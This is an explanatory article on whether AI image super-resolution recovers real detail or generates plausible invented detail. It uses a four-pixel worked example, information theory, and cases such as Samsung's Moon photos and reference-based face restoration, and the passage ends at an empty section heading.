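# Does AI Super-Resolution Recover Real Detail or Invent It?

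## How cameras lose detail and upscalers fill it in

AI super-resolution enlarges a small or blurred image with a program that has learned from other images what sharp pictures tend to look like. The program, called an upscaler, outputs more pixels than it takes in. *Deep Learning Empowered Super-Resolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 150 methods for single images and lists surveillance video, medical imaging and old photographs among the applications. The term "super-resolution" has other uses, as *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution* (2012) points out. Super-resolution microscopy, for example, changes the optics to get past the limit set by diffraction.

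In September 2026 Auckland police posted a photograph of a recovered Fender bass guitar. The photograph showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, which was not on the guitar itself. Police told the broadcaster RNZ that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus", according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026).

An upscaler recovers detail if the camera's record, together with true constraints on the scene, allows only one possibility. It generates detail if several possibilities fit the record equally well and the program picks one using what it learned in training. Generated detail can still be true, as a guess can. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the camera lost.

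### What the camera records

Write x for the scene, meaning the detailed image that a better camera would have recorded from the same place, and y for the measurement, the low-resolution image that the actual camera did record. In experiments researchers have x as well, and call it the original or the ground truth. The forward model is the rule by which the scene becomes the measurement. Its usual form is

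y = Ax + n

where x and y are lists of pixel brightnesses, A is a table of weights and n is noise. Each row of A holds the weights with which the scene's pixels add up to one measured pixel. If a camera pixel covers a block of four by four scene pixels and averages them, its row holds 1/16 sixteen times and zeros elsewhere. Lens blur spreads the weights over a wider area. File compression does not fit the formula exactly, and it discards detail of its own.

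Averaging pixels loses information that no later processing of the averaged image alone can restore, a limit that information theory formalizes as the data processing inequality. *The myth of “enhance this image”*, an essay on the film and television cliché, gives the example of four pixels averaged into one, which produce the same grey whether two were black and two white or all four were already that grey.

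The loss is large. Fourfold enlargement multiplies both width and height by four, so a block of 16 output pixels replaces each input pixel. In a greyscale image with 256 brightness levels, each pixel takes 8 bits, so every 8 measured bits become 128 output bits. If an input pixel is mid-grey, level 128, the block that replaces it must have an average that rounds to 128 to match it. About 2 percent of the 2¹²⁸ possible blocks do, which leaves roughly 2¹²², or 7 followed by 36 zeros, too many to enumerate.

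The count depends heavily on brightness. Only about 245,000 blocks match an input pixel at level 0, because 16 pixels that average to black must all lie within seven levels of black. If the image was properly exposed, almost no detail is lost in such a pixel. Most of the lost detail is in the mid-tones, where a fine pattern of light and dark can average out to grey.

Nearly all of the 2¹²² blocks look like television static, not part of a photograph. In practice, only the feasible set matters, which is all the realistic scenes that would have produced the same measurement, within the noise. These scenes may look identical for a patch of clear sky, but may include many different letters for a patch that held small lettering.

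"Realistic" brings in knowledge from outside the measurement. A prior is whatever one assumes or has learned about which scenes are likely before seeing the measurement. The posterior gives the probabilities of the possible scenes once prior and measurement are combined, and Bayes' rule does the combining:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The left side is the posterior. The factor p(y | x) comes from the forward model and measures how well the scene x fits what the camera recorded, and p(x) is the prior. If two scenes fit equally well, p(y | x) is the same for both, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors. Any tendency of an upscaler to produce one rather than the other, however strong, therefore comes entirely from the prior.

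### A strip of four pixels

We can check all of this by hand with a very small example. The scene is a strip of four fine pixels, two dark (0) and two bright (1), in any order. The camera has two wide pixels, and each records the average of one adjacent pair of fine pixels, without noise.

| Scene x | Measurement y |
|---|---|
| 1100 | (1, 0) |
| 0011 | (0, 1) |
| 0101 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 0110 | (1/2, 1/2) |
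| 1001 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 1010 | (1/2, 1/2) |

Only one scene produces the measurement (1, 0). An average of 1 requires both pixels in the pair to be fully bright, so an upscaler that outputs 1100 has recovered four pixels from two. The measurement (1/2, 1/2) has a feasible set of four scenes. It shows that each pair has exactly one bright pixel but not which side that pixel is on, so any output that places it on one side contains generated detail. If all six patterns were equally likely beforehand, the posterior gives each of the four a probability of 1/4.

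The null space is the set of changes to a scene that do not affect the measurement. For this camera, it contains every change of the form (a, −a, b, −b), which brightens one pixel of a pair and darkens the other by the same amount. Adding (1, −1, 0, 0) to 0110 gives 1010, and the camera records the same two greys. When a camera averages a block of 16 pixels, 15 of the 16 independent ways to change the block are in the null space.

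*Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) uses this to split any image x into two parts. The measurement fixes the first part, A†Ax, where A† is the pseudo-inverse of A. For an averaging camera, A† just repeats each measured value across its block. The second part, x − A†Ax, lies in the null space, so the camera turns it into zeros. For example, the scene 0110 splits into a flat grey (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and a remainder (−1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2). All four scenes in the feasible set share the flat grey and differ only in the remainder.

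An output has data consistency if it reproduces the measurement when shrunk again. This is a useful check, because an output that fails it contradicts the camera. Passing it is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues write the general consistent answer as

x̂ = A†y + (I − A†A)x̄

where I leaves an image as it is and x̄ may be any image whatever. One could put a photograph of a different person in the place of x̄, and the result would still shrink to exactly the right measurement.

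### Interpolation

Interpolation, the older way to enlarge an image, uses no training examples. It computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the measured pixels around it. Bilinear interpolation uses only the closest pixels, while bicubic interpolation fits a smoother curve through a wider neighbourhood. *Zoom, enhance*, an interactive teaching page, describes choosing between such methods as choosing how smoothly to smear the measurements.

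On the strip, linear interpolation turns (1/2, 1/2) into four equal greys. It turns (1, 0) into (1, 3/4, 1/4, 0), a soft edge where the only possible scene has a hard one. This output fails the consistency check because it shrinks to (7/8, 1/8). Back-projection, which the same page demonstrates, corrects this. It simulates what the camera would have recorded from the current guess, compares this with the real measurement and uses the difference to adjust the guess. Here it would add 1/8 to both left-hand pixels and subtract 1/8 from both right-hand ones, after which the averages match. The flat grey from (1/2, 1/2) would not change because it already matches the measurement, though it is wrong about every pixel of every scene that could have produced that measurement.

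### Regression upscalers

To do better than this, a program needs a prior, which an upscaler learns from examples. Training requires pairs of images of the same scene, one small and one sharp. Developers usually make these pairs by shrinking sharp photographs. Zhang and colleagues explain that simulating everything that degrades a real picture is hard, so most researchers use only bicubic shrinking or a Gaussian blur. The methods in their survey assume one of these unless it says otherwise.

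Training then repeats one cycle many times. The upscaler, a neural network, enlarges a small image. The training program compares the result with the sharp original, pixel by pixel, and adjusts the network's internal weights a little in the direction that reduces the difference. Over N pairs, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

Σ ‖D_θ(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

where D_θ(yᵢ) is the network's output for the i-th small image and xᵢ is the original. A program trained to minimise average pixel error in this way is a regression upscaler. The network may be convolutional, building its output from local patterns, or a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to each other.

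The network learns both the prior and the forward model implicitly from the pairs, so the prior depends on the photographs in the collection and the forward model depends on the program the developers used to shrink them. A surveillance camera with a dirty lens and heavy compression has a different forward model. Wang and colleagues report that networks trained on pairs perform poorly when the inputs differ in kind from the training data.

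If the four ambiguous patterns are equally common in the training set, the leftmost pixel is dark in half of the strips that shrink to (1/2, 1/2) and bright in the other half. An upscaler that outputs brightness g for that pixel has an average squared error of (g² + (1 − g)²)/2, which is smallest at g = 1/2. The same holds for the other three pixels, so a regression upscaler that minimises this error outputs flat grey, a picture that occurs nowhere in its training set. For the unambiguous input (1, 0), it outputs 1100 exactly, which is more accurate than interpolation.

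If the training set is changed so that 0110 makes up 70 percent of the ambiguous strips and each of the other three makes up 10 percent, the output for the same measurement becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2), with a visible bright band in the middle. The band comes from the proportions in the training set, since the camera and the scene are unchanged. If the real strip is 1001, its middle is dark and the bright band is wrong.

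The average always minimizes squared error. Many developers instead use the absolute difference, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most widely adopted measure, and which the median minimizes for each pixel. The median can be sharp on a strip as simple as this one, but Zhang and colleagues write that both measures tend to produce overly smooth results on photographs. The blur is still useful to anyone who wants information from the picture, because it tends to appear where the upscaler had several possibilities to average.

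### Generative upscalers

Most people who enlarge a photograph do not want blur. A generative upscaler is trained to produce realistic images, and in effect it picks one possible scene. *Hallucination Score* (2025) explains that regression methods average over the posterior (the distribution of possible originals given the input image), while generative methods can sample one original from it.

The earlier technique is adversarial training. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) introduced SRGAN, which keeps a loss term that compares the output with the original and adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell upscaled images from real sharp ones. The upscaler learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Human raters found SRGAN's fourfold enlargements considerably more photo-realistic than those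 of competing methods.

Flat grey never occurs among the original strips, so the discriminator soon learns to reject it, and the upscaler moves towards patterns that do occur, such as 0110. The measurement is equally consistent with the other three patterns. An adversarial upscaler without a random input still returns the same pattern on every run, so repeating the enlargement does not reveal that the others were possible.

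Most recent generative upscalers use diffusion. Training starts from a sharp original x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so x₀ gradually disappears into the noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean image, moves a small step towards that estimate, and repeats.

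Saharia, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement*, adapted this to upscaling in a system called SR3. According to *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution* (2026), SR3 enlarges the small image once by bicubic interpolation, then gives the network this blurred enlargement as a guide at every step, alongside the noisy picture. In a test on faces enlarged eightfold, people mistook SR3's output for the real photograph nearly half the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while no adversarial method exceeded 34 percent. The test measured realism, so a convincing picture of the wrong face would have scored just as well.

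With the input (1/2, 1/2), a diffusion upscaler's first estimate of the clean strip is close to flat grey, because the noise doesn't yet favour any pattern. After a few steps, the second and third pixels may by chance be slightly brighter than the others. That makes 0110 the most likely completion, so the following estimates move closer to it until the strip is sharp. Another random start ends in 1010. A perfectly trained upscaler would produce each of the four patterns in a quarter of its runs, or 0110 in 70 percent of them if it learned from the lopsided training set. The user normally sees the result of one run.

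Guidance of this kind encourages data consistency but doesn't guarantee it. Wang and colleagues enforce it, at least when the forward model is known and there is no noise. At each step, they keep only the null-space part of the network's estimate and replace the rest with the measured values. If the estimate is (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1), its pairs average 0.55 and 0.4, but the camera recorded 1/2 for both. Subtracting each pair's own average and adding 1/2 gives (0.15, 0.85, 0.8, 0.2), which fits the measurement exactly and still leans towards 0110. They use this method to enlarge images by up to 256 times in each dimension. At that scale, each measured value corresponds to 65,536 output pixels, so consistency constrains the output very little.

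The source of the prior has also changed. *SCEESR* (2025) contrasts ResShift, a diffusion upscaler trained from scratch on image pairs, with StableSR, which uses the small image to steer Stable Diffusion, a ready-made text-to-image model. *GramSR* (2026) describes such models as powerful semantic priors because they associate words with how things look. Many small steps take time and computing power, so developers are now compressing the process into one step, which is the aim of *MeanSR* (2026) among others. One such system, OSEDiff, starts from the low-quality image and skips the random noise. The feasible set is as large as before, but users no longer see the variation between runs that would have shown them which details were not determined by the small image.

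Some upscalers first try to recognise what the small image shows. SeeSR generates tags from the image and uses them to prompt the generator. If a tag is wrong, the generator adds sharp, well-formed detail that belongs to some other object. *Hallucination Score* shows an example where SeeSR covered a stone with feathers.

The usual word for this is hallucination, and its meaning has shifted. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, Baker and Kanade (2002) used it neutrally for their own method, which recognised local features in small images of faces and printed text and sharpened them accordingly. *Hallucination Score* uses it for a fault, graded by how readily a viewer would notice it, so a slightly altered texture hardly counts. That definition suits a maker of phone cameras, but when a picture is to be used as evidence, the errors nobody notices are more dangerous, and the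 term has to cover any realistic-looking generated detail that doesn't match the scene.

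## What processing can and cannot add

We can use information theory to measure, in bits, how much a camera loses. A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. For the four-pixel strip, we can count how many bits of an upscaled picture come from the scene and see which extra inputs would raise that count.

### Entropy and mutual information

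Entropy measures uncertainty. If a scene X can take several forms x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out which scene is the real one. When all the possible scenes are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. The strip has six equally likely patterns, so its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

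A measurement Y usually leaves some of this uncertainty in place. To find out how much, take the posterior for each possible measurement, compute its entropy, and average the results, weighting each measurement by how often it occurs. The average is the conditional entropy, H(X | Y). Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty from before the measurement to after it:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

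It is zero if X and Y are independent, and it can never exceed H(X).

A third of the strips produce (1, 0) or (0, 1), which leave no uncertainty. The other two-thirds produce (1/2, 1/2), which leaves four equally likely strips, or 2 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 bits. The measurement therefore supplies 2.58 − 1.33 = 1.25 bits about the strip, a little under half of the original uncertainty.

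### The data processing inequality

An upscaler that receives only the measurement is the last link in a chain:

scene X → measurement Y → output Z

The arrows mean that the output depends on the scene only through the measurement. If two scenes produce the same measurement, any given output is equally likely for both. For every chain of this kind, the data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

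The proof takes one line:

H(X | Z) ≥ H(X | Y, Z) = H(X | Y)

The first step holds because the logarithm is concave, so an extra fact can raise uncertainty in a particular case but not on average. The second step follows from the chain, because anyone who already has the measurement learns nothing more about the scene from a picture computed from it. Subtracting each side from H(X) reverses the inequality sign and gives the result.

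The proof doesn't depend on how the upscaler works, so the same limit applies to bicubic interpolation, today's largest diffusion model and any future program. It also applies to several upscalers together, because Z can stand for all their outputs. If five programs enlarge the same blurred image of a number plate and all five show a B, their agreement adds no information to what the blurred image already contained. They may agree because they learned from similar photographs.

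The inequality rules out an output that distinguishes between possible scenes better than the measurement did. It still allows a lucky guess, or an output that people find easier to read. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for decisions between two classes. An ideal classifier makes at least as many errors on the processed data as on the original data, although a real classifier, trained on limited examples, can still gain from processing. Suppose the question is whether the leftmost pixel of the strip is bright. The measurement settles it in a third of cases and leaves both answers equally likely in the rest, so the best possible average score is two-thirds, with or without an upscaler.

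Real images have noise and continuous brightness, and there the count of possible scenes gives way to a measure of spread. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, describe restoration by the same chain and define the "inherent uncertainty" of a problem as

N(X | Y) = (1/2πe) · e^(2h(X | Y)/d)

where h is the continuous version of conditional entropy, in natural units, and d is the number of values in the image. Their simplest example is a single brightness value with variance 1, to which the camera adds noise with variance σ². If both follow a bell curve, the inherent uncertainty is σ²/(1 + σ²). With noise as strong as the signal, half the original variance remains, whatever method anyone then uses to estimate the brightness.

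### Bits that come from somewhere else

A sharp output can contain more bits than the measurement. The inequality limits only the bits that concern the scene. For three of the upscalers described above, trained on the six patterns in equal numbers, the totals are:

| Output when the measurement is (1/2, 1/2) | Bits in the output | Bits about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey every time (regression) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
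| 0110 every time (adversarial, no random input) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One of the four patterns at random (diffusion) | 2.58 | 1.25 |

The diffusion upscaler's outputs have the same entropy as real strips, 2.58 bits, as they must to look real. But 1.33 of those bits come from the random noise at the start of the process, which is unrelated to the scene.

The adversarial upscaler's output contains exactly as much information as flat grey, because 0110 is in effect its code for "two greys". Anyone who knew the program could convert the sharp picture back into the blurred one without loss, but other viewers will mistake the bright middle for observed detail.

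An upscaler can also lose information. One that produced 0110 for every input, including (1, 0), would output a realistic strip that contained no information about the scene. This is one reason to keep the original file when enhancing a picture.

### Training data is information about other scenes

There is an obvious objection. A network trained on millions of photographs has absorbed a great deal of information, and the chain from scene to measurement to output leaves all of it out. To put it back, let S stand for everything else that affects the output, including the training set and the random numbers. The inequality then becomes

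I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) + I(X; S | Y)

The last term is the information S adds about the scene beyond what the measurement provides. If S is independent of this particular scene and of the noise in its measurement, the term is zero and the earlier limit applies again.

Training data does help. Suppose the lopsided training set from the earlier example, with 0110 in 70 percent of the ambiguous strips, matches the proportions in the world. The entropy of the strip is then only 2.16 bits, and the uncertainty that remains after the measurement falls from 1.33 bits to 0.90. The measurement still supplies 1.25 bits. The whole improvement comes from knowing the proportions before the camera takes the picture, and it would be the same for any strip in front of the lens.

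An upscaler that has learned these proportions and always outputs 0110 is right about 70 percent of the time on ambiguous strips, compared with about 25 percent for a blind guess. That is a large gain for someone restoring holiday pictures. But the program also draws every 1001 as 0110, and these errors look just as sharp as its correct results. Its success rate also changes if the strips in actual use differ from those in the training set. If only 10 percent of the ambiguous strips are 0110, the same program is wrong nine times out of ten.

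Someone who did not know the proportions would have reason to change their expectations about this strip after seeing the training set, but they would have the same reason to change them about every other strip. For S to add something about this particular scene, it has to depend on the scene. A training set does if it contains another photograph of the same thing, and a text prompt does if the person who typed it was there and remembers the words on the sign.

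### More frames

The most direct way to learn more about a scene is to measure it again. On the noiseless strip, a second exposure from the same position adds nothing because it gives the same two numbers. On a real camera, it reduces noise, and *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of phone cameras, notes that averaging frames of a static scene reduces noise by a factor of the square root of the number of frames. To add new detail, the second exposure must be shifted by a fraction of a pixel, so that each camera pixel covers a different part of the scene.

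If the camera moves by one fine pixel, half the width of a camera pixel, it records the average of the middle two fine pixels.

| Scene | First exposure | Second exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | (1, 0) | 1/2 |
| 0011 | (0, 1) | 1/2 |
| 0101 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| 0110 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| 1001 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| 1010 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |

Four scenes now each have a unique combination of readings, and only 0101 and 1010 still share one. Those two make up a third of all strips and leave 1 bit unresolved when they occur, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.33 bits on average and the two exposures together supply 2.25 bits. The second exposure adds exactly one bit, and the upscaler needs no training to use it.

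Phones have worked this way since 2018, when Google introduced Super Res Zoom on the Pixel 3. *Handheld Multi-Frame Super-Resolution* (Wronski, Garcia-Dorado and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which requires frames that have different sub-pixel offsets and are aliased. Aliasing occurs when the lens projects finer detail onto the sensor than the pixels can represent, so that fine patterns show up as false coarse ones, such as the moiré on a striped shirt. The false pattern changes when the camera moves, and the changes reveal the fine pattern. If the lens had blurred the stripes away, every frame would be equally grey, and combining them would not recover the stripes.

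The offsets come from tremor in the user's hand. Wronski and colleagues examined gyroscope data from 86 bursts that ten people had taken during ordinary photography. The phone's rotation had no preferred direction, and its standard deviation corresponded to a shift of 0.89 pixels in the image. In 20 bursts they also measured the sub-pixel offsets directly, and these covered the whole range between one pixel and the next, with some bias towards whole pixels. On a tripod, the phone can replace the missing tremor by moving its image stabiliser slightly between frames.

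The program picks one frame as the base, aligns small tiles of the others to it, and adds their readings where they belong on a finer grid. This also helps with colour. Each pixel of an ordinary sensor measures only red, green or blue, so two-thirds of a normal colour photograph is already reconstructed from neighbouring pixels (Wronski and Milanfar, 2018, *See Better and Further with Super Res Zoom on the Pixel 3*). When the frames are shifted, a red pixel from one frame lands where the base frame measured only green, so the program can use a measured red value there instead of an estimate.

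Wronski and colleagues made artificial bursts of 15 shifted frames from two sets of reference images, 43 in all, and compared the merged results with those of programs given a single frame, including a trained neural network. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. Merging scored 42.9 and 41.3 decibels on the two sets, and the network scored 39.7 and 37.6. The artificial frames were aliased by design, which favoured merging somewhat, but the extra measurements still gave clearly better results than a learned prior on the same images.

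When Wronski and colleagues photographed a test chart with a Pixel 3, merging frames brought a significant improvement at 1.5 times enlargement, a small one up to 2 times, and none beyond that, because the lens delivers no finer detail. *Handheld Burst Super-Resolution Meets Multi-Exposure Satellite Imagery* (Lafenetre, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to satellites and also reports recovered detail up to a factor of 2. Poor light lowers this limit, and in the dark the main benefit of merging is less noise.

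Many phones offer far more zoom than this, and they make up part of the difference with single-image upscaling, often in the same photograph. Google still ran its own learned upscaler, RAISR, on Super Res Zoom pictures to improve how they looked. Wronski and Milanfar write that such programs can sharpen edges and synthesise some textures, "but they cannot recover natural high-resolution details". That is slightly too strong, as the strip (1, 0) shows, but it fairly describes what happens to fine texture.

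Merged detail can be false as well. The method assumes that the frames show the same scene, so the program leaves out regions that differ too much from the base frame, as when a bus passes, and uses a single frame there. Smaller changes can get through. Wronski and colleagues show ripples on water and moving leaves that the program treated as fine detail and merged into patterns that were never there.

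Newer work applies the same principle with different methods. *SuperF* (2025) represents the picture as a continuous function of position and adjusts that function and the alignment of the frames together until both fit. It needs no high-resolution training images, so its detail cannot have come from photographs of other scenes.

### Planned motion

Much larger gains are possible if the movement is exact. Litterio, Lizarazo-Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Resolution with Structured Motion*, put a camera on a computer-controlled stage and aimed at eight times the resolution in each direction. They photographed a still target from 64 positions on an eight-by-eight grid, each an eighth of a pixel from the next, and interleaved the readings into one large image H. Every value in H is still an average over a full camera pixel, so H is a blurred version of the picture J that they wanted:

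H = J ⊗ B

Here B is a square box eight fine pixels wide, and ⊗ means sliding it across the picture and averaging. This blur can be undone for most patterns, but a box erases a few spatial frequencies completely. In the strip, for example, every pair of neighbours in both 0101 and 1010 averages 1/2, so no shift of a two-pixel-wide sensor pixel within the strip can distinguish them. A pixel three wide could, since the first three fine pixels average 1/3 in one case and 2/3 in the other, and all 2.58 bits would then be recovered. Litterio and colleagues likewise suggest using pixels of two sizes in real cameras, because the two sizes erase different frequencies and would remove nearly all the ambiguity.

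With pixels of one size, they filled the gaps with a simple prior that favours pictures made of flat areas with sharp edges. This is also their answer to Baker and Kanade, who had shown that the ambiguity left by a set of frames grows quickly with the enlargement. In one test, the striped overalls of a LEGO figure were a uniform tone in the single photograph but had visible stripes in the reconstruction. The stripes were three to four times narrower than a camera pixel, so the real gain was a factor of 3 or 4, although the grid was built for a factor of 8. Conditions were close to ideal, with a fixed target, constant light and ten frames averaged at each position. A version with one frame per position still showed fine detail.

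The same paper also shows that motion blur can help. A still camera shows only which pixel a point of light falls in. If the camera moves by exactly one pixel during the exposure, the light spreads over two neighbouring pixels, and the ratio of the two readings gives the point's position. Readings of 3 and 1 put it a quarter of the way from the centre of the first pixel to the centre of the second.

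In simulations, Litterio and colleagues extended this to 128-by-128-pixel pictures of scattered letters, which they recorded in a single exposure with a vibrating 32-by-32-pixel sensor. The letters were unreadable when the sensor stood still but almost perfect in the reconstruction when it moved. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the movement changed the measurement before any processing began. The reconstruction also relied on knowing the sensor's exact path and that the picture was nearly empty, and errors increased with the number of letters. A blurred frame from a security camera usually shows a fuller scene and comes with no exact record of how the camera moved.

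### Photographs of the same person

Other pictures of the same subject can help, even if they are years older. *PFStorer* (Varanka, Toivonen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal reason for using them on faces. Past a certain level of damage, it argues, no restoration program can recover the right identity from the damaged picture alone. A program that also has high-quality photographs of the same person still can, because the damage does not affect those photographs. In the terms used above, the photographs are an input S that depends on the scene.

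The personalised program starts from a general face restorer and takes about ten minutes to adjust added components to fit a handful of photographs of one person. Its developers tested it on heavily degraded pictures of 20 celebrities, with five reference photographs each. They measured likeness with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns a face into a list of numbers, by comparing the list for the output with the list for the original. A perfect match scores 100. The degraded pictures scored 22, the general restorer 34, the best rival without references 38, and the personalised program 57. Forty human judges also preferred its likeness by a wide margin.

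*FaceMe* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate training for each person by extracting identity features from one to four photographs and feeding them to a diffusion model. On 150 celebrities, it scored 0.65 out of 1 for likeness, while the best programs without references scored 0.55. However, the identity features come partly from ArcFace, which also computes the likeness score, so the model receives the same quantities that the test checks. The score of 57 for *PFStorer* does not have this problem.

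In both experiments, the reference photos improved the likeness much more than the pixel accuracy. The peak signal-to-noise ratio of the personalised *PFStorer* output was 22.6 decibels, about the same as that of the degraded input. In *FaceMe*, the ratio fell from 24.9 to 24.4 decibels when the identity features were switched on. This makes sense because a portrait from another day shows the lasting shape of someone's nose but very little about where a strand of hair lay when the damaged picture was taken. Varanka and colleagues show a case in which the person's appearance had changed between the reference photos and the damaged picture, and the output followed the references.

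The benefit also depends on having reference photographs of the right person. *PFStorer*'s training includes a step in which the model has to produce the face from the references alone, without the damaged picture. A model trained this way can draw the wrong man if it is given photographs of him. A family restoring a wedding picture knows who is in it, but an investigator trying to identify someone in a picture does not. The investigator would have to assume the answer in order to choose the references, and the resemblance in the output would come from that assumption.

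Some "references" contain no new information. For three collections of real low-quality photographs, Liu and colleagues had no other pictures of the people. They ran each poor image through another restorer, CodeFormer, and had a generator produce new portraits of the resulting face to serve as references. The poor image was the only source of information about that particular person, so by the data processing inequality the portraits add nothing about what the person looked like. Liu and colleagues scored the program's outputs on these collections only for realism, and it came first on two of the three.

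### The Moon

When a subject looks the same in everyone's photographs, the training set can already contain pictures of it, so the user does not have to supply any. The Moon is the best example because it always keeps nearly the same side towards the Earth.

In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested whether Samsung phones add detail to photos of the Moon. According to Wccftech's *Samsung’s Moon Shots Using The Company’s ‘Space Zoom’ Technology Are Fake*, the user shrank a sharp picture of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, and enlarged the result fourfold. The user then displayed it on a monitor in a dark room and photographed it from across the room with the phone's zoom, MobileSyrup reports. The phone's picture had craters where the monitor had shown only a blur. Processing might partly reverse the blur, but shrinking the picture had permanently removed its finest detail,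 so any craters that fine could not have come from the monitor.

MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) notes that Samsung had earlier denied applying overlays or texture effects to Moon pictures. Days after the test, Samsung (2023) published an explanation of how the feature works. At 25 times zoom or more, the phone first merges over ten frames, which can recover true detail in the way described above. If a feature called Scene Optimizer has recognised the Moon, a "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning then processes the merged picture. Samsung trained the recogniser on the Moon's phases as seen from Earth, and it does not work on the far side or when clouds cover the Moon. The explanation does not say which images were used to train the enhancement engine, so it does not show how closely that network has memorised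 particular craters. Samsung ends by promising to reduce "potential confusion" between the real Moon and an image of it, which in effect admits that the phone could mistake one for the other.

Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its writer and more than half a dozen colleagues tried to repeat the result with the same source image, but their best photo was only slightly less blurry than the original. The recogniser may not have responded in their set-up, though nobody has shown this. The case for added craters therefore rests on one striking test and on Samsung's own description, which is consistent with that test.

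TechRadar's *Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra shoots for the moon and fakes the landing* defends the feature by arguing that the added details are provably there. This is a good argument for a photograph of the real Moon, because "This is the Moon" is a true constraint on the scene. Together with the measurement, it largely determines what the large craters look like, so they count as recovered detail. When the phone points at a monitor, the constraint is false and the same craters are hallucinations, even though the picture may look identical.

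Even in a photograph of the real Moon, such craters give almost no information about the night it was taken, because they would have been the same on any other night. If a new crater had formed that was too small for the camera to record, an engine trained on the old surface would still draw the old surface. TechRadar defends this processing only for the Moon and expects trouble if phones apply it to anything closer. Most things people photograph are closer than the Moon and do change.

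## When missing detail can be worked out

Missing detail can be worked out if only one realistic scene fits the measurement. The craters of the real Moon are an example, so the common warning that lost detail is gone for good is too strong. How often detail can be recovered this way depends on which scenes count as realistic.

Suppose the strip of four pixels always shows one bright bar, two pixels wide. Only three scenes remain, 1100, 0110 and 0011, and their measurements are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). Each measurement fits a single scene, so an upscaler designed for such bars restores every strip perfectly, including 0110, which looks like two equal greys when measured. This is compatible with the data processing inequality because the measurement supplies the full entropy of three equally likely scenes, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

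Without noise, an upscaler can reliably restore a class of scenes if and only if no two of them differ by a change in the null space. The scenes 1100 and 0110 differ by (1, 0, −1, 0), which the camera registers as (1/2, −1/2). The scenes 0110 and 1001 differ by (1, −1, −1, 1), which the camera does not register, so no upscaler can reliably restore a class that contains both.

If the belief about the bar is false and the real strip is 1001, the upscaler still returns 0110. All four pixels are wrong, each by twice as much as if the upscaler had returned flat grey. The output still passes the data consistency check because 0110 shrinks to exactly what the camera recorded. In this example, no measurement could reveal that the belief is false, because every strip with two bright pixels produces a pair of readings that some bar would also produce.

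### Why more frames stop helping

In work presented in 2000 and published in full in 2002, Baker and Kanade studied how much of an image low-resolution frames can determine with only a weak prior. Nearly all upscalers of the time looked for an image that would reproduce every low-resolution frame when shifted and shrunk. Many images usually fit, so the programs used a smoothness prior, which favors smooth images. Baker and Kanade proved that the frames provide less and less useful information as the magnification grows. At large magnifications, any smoothness prior gave results with very little fine detail.

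Baker and Kanade (2001), in a chapter on the same work in *Super-Resolution*, add that this happens with any number of frames, even noiseless ones. Although each shifted frame of the strip added information, this still happens because a camera rounds each reading to a whole brightness level, which discards whatever is smaller than half a level.

Take a plain grey wall at level 100 with one tiny dot on it at level 227, and a camera whose pixels each average 16 by 16 scene pixels. The dot raises the reading of one camera pixel by 127/256, to just under 100.5, which the camera rounds to 100. Moving the camera does not help, because the dot never contributes more than 1/256 of any reading. Every frame is the same flat grey, and a thousand noiseless frames reveal no more than one. At fourfold enlargement each reading averages only 16 scene pixels, so a dot must be within about seven levels of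 the wall to vanish like this. (A little noise would actually help, by pushing some readings over the rounding threshold, but only for someone who can average a great many frames of a still scene.)

A smoothness prior then picks the smoothest image that fits, which is a bare wall. Baker and Kanade instead proposed a "hallucination" algorithm, which used low- and high-resolution training samples to sharpen the features it recognised. They also called it "recogstruction", but researchers kept the first name and still call the enlargement of faces "face hallucination".

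They tested it on frontal views of faces and on printed Roman text, where it clearly beat the older methods in both appearance and average pixel error. The pixel error matters more here because it compares the output with the true original. The lower error means that the added detail was closer to the truth than the blur it replaced. Both subjects suit the method well because frontal faces have their features in much the same places and printed text uses a few dozen shapes. A blurred letter in a known font may therefore have only one match, which the experiments with number plates will test.

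### Separated points of light

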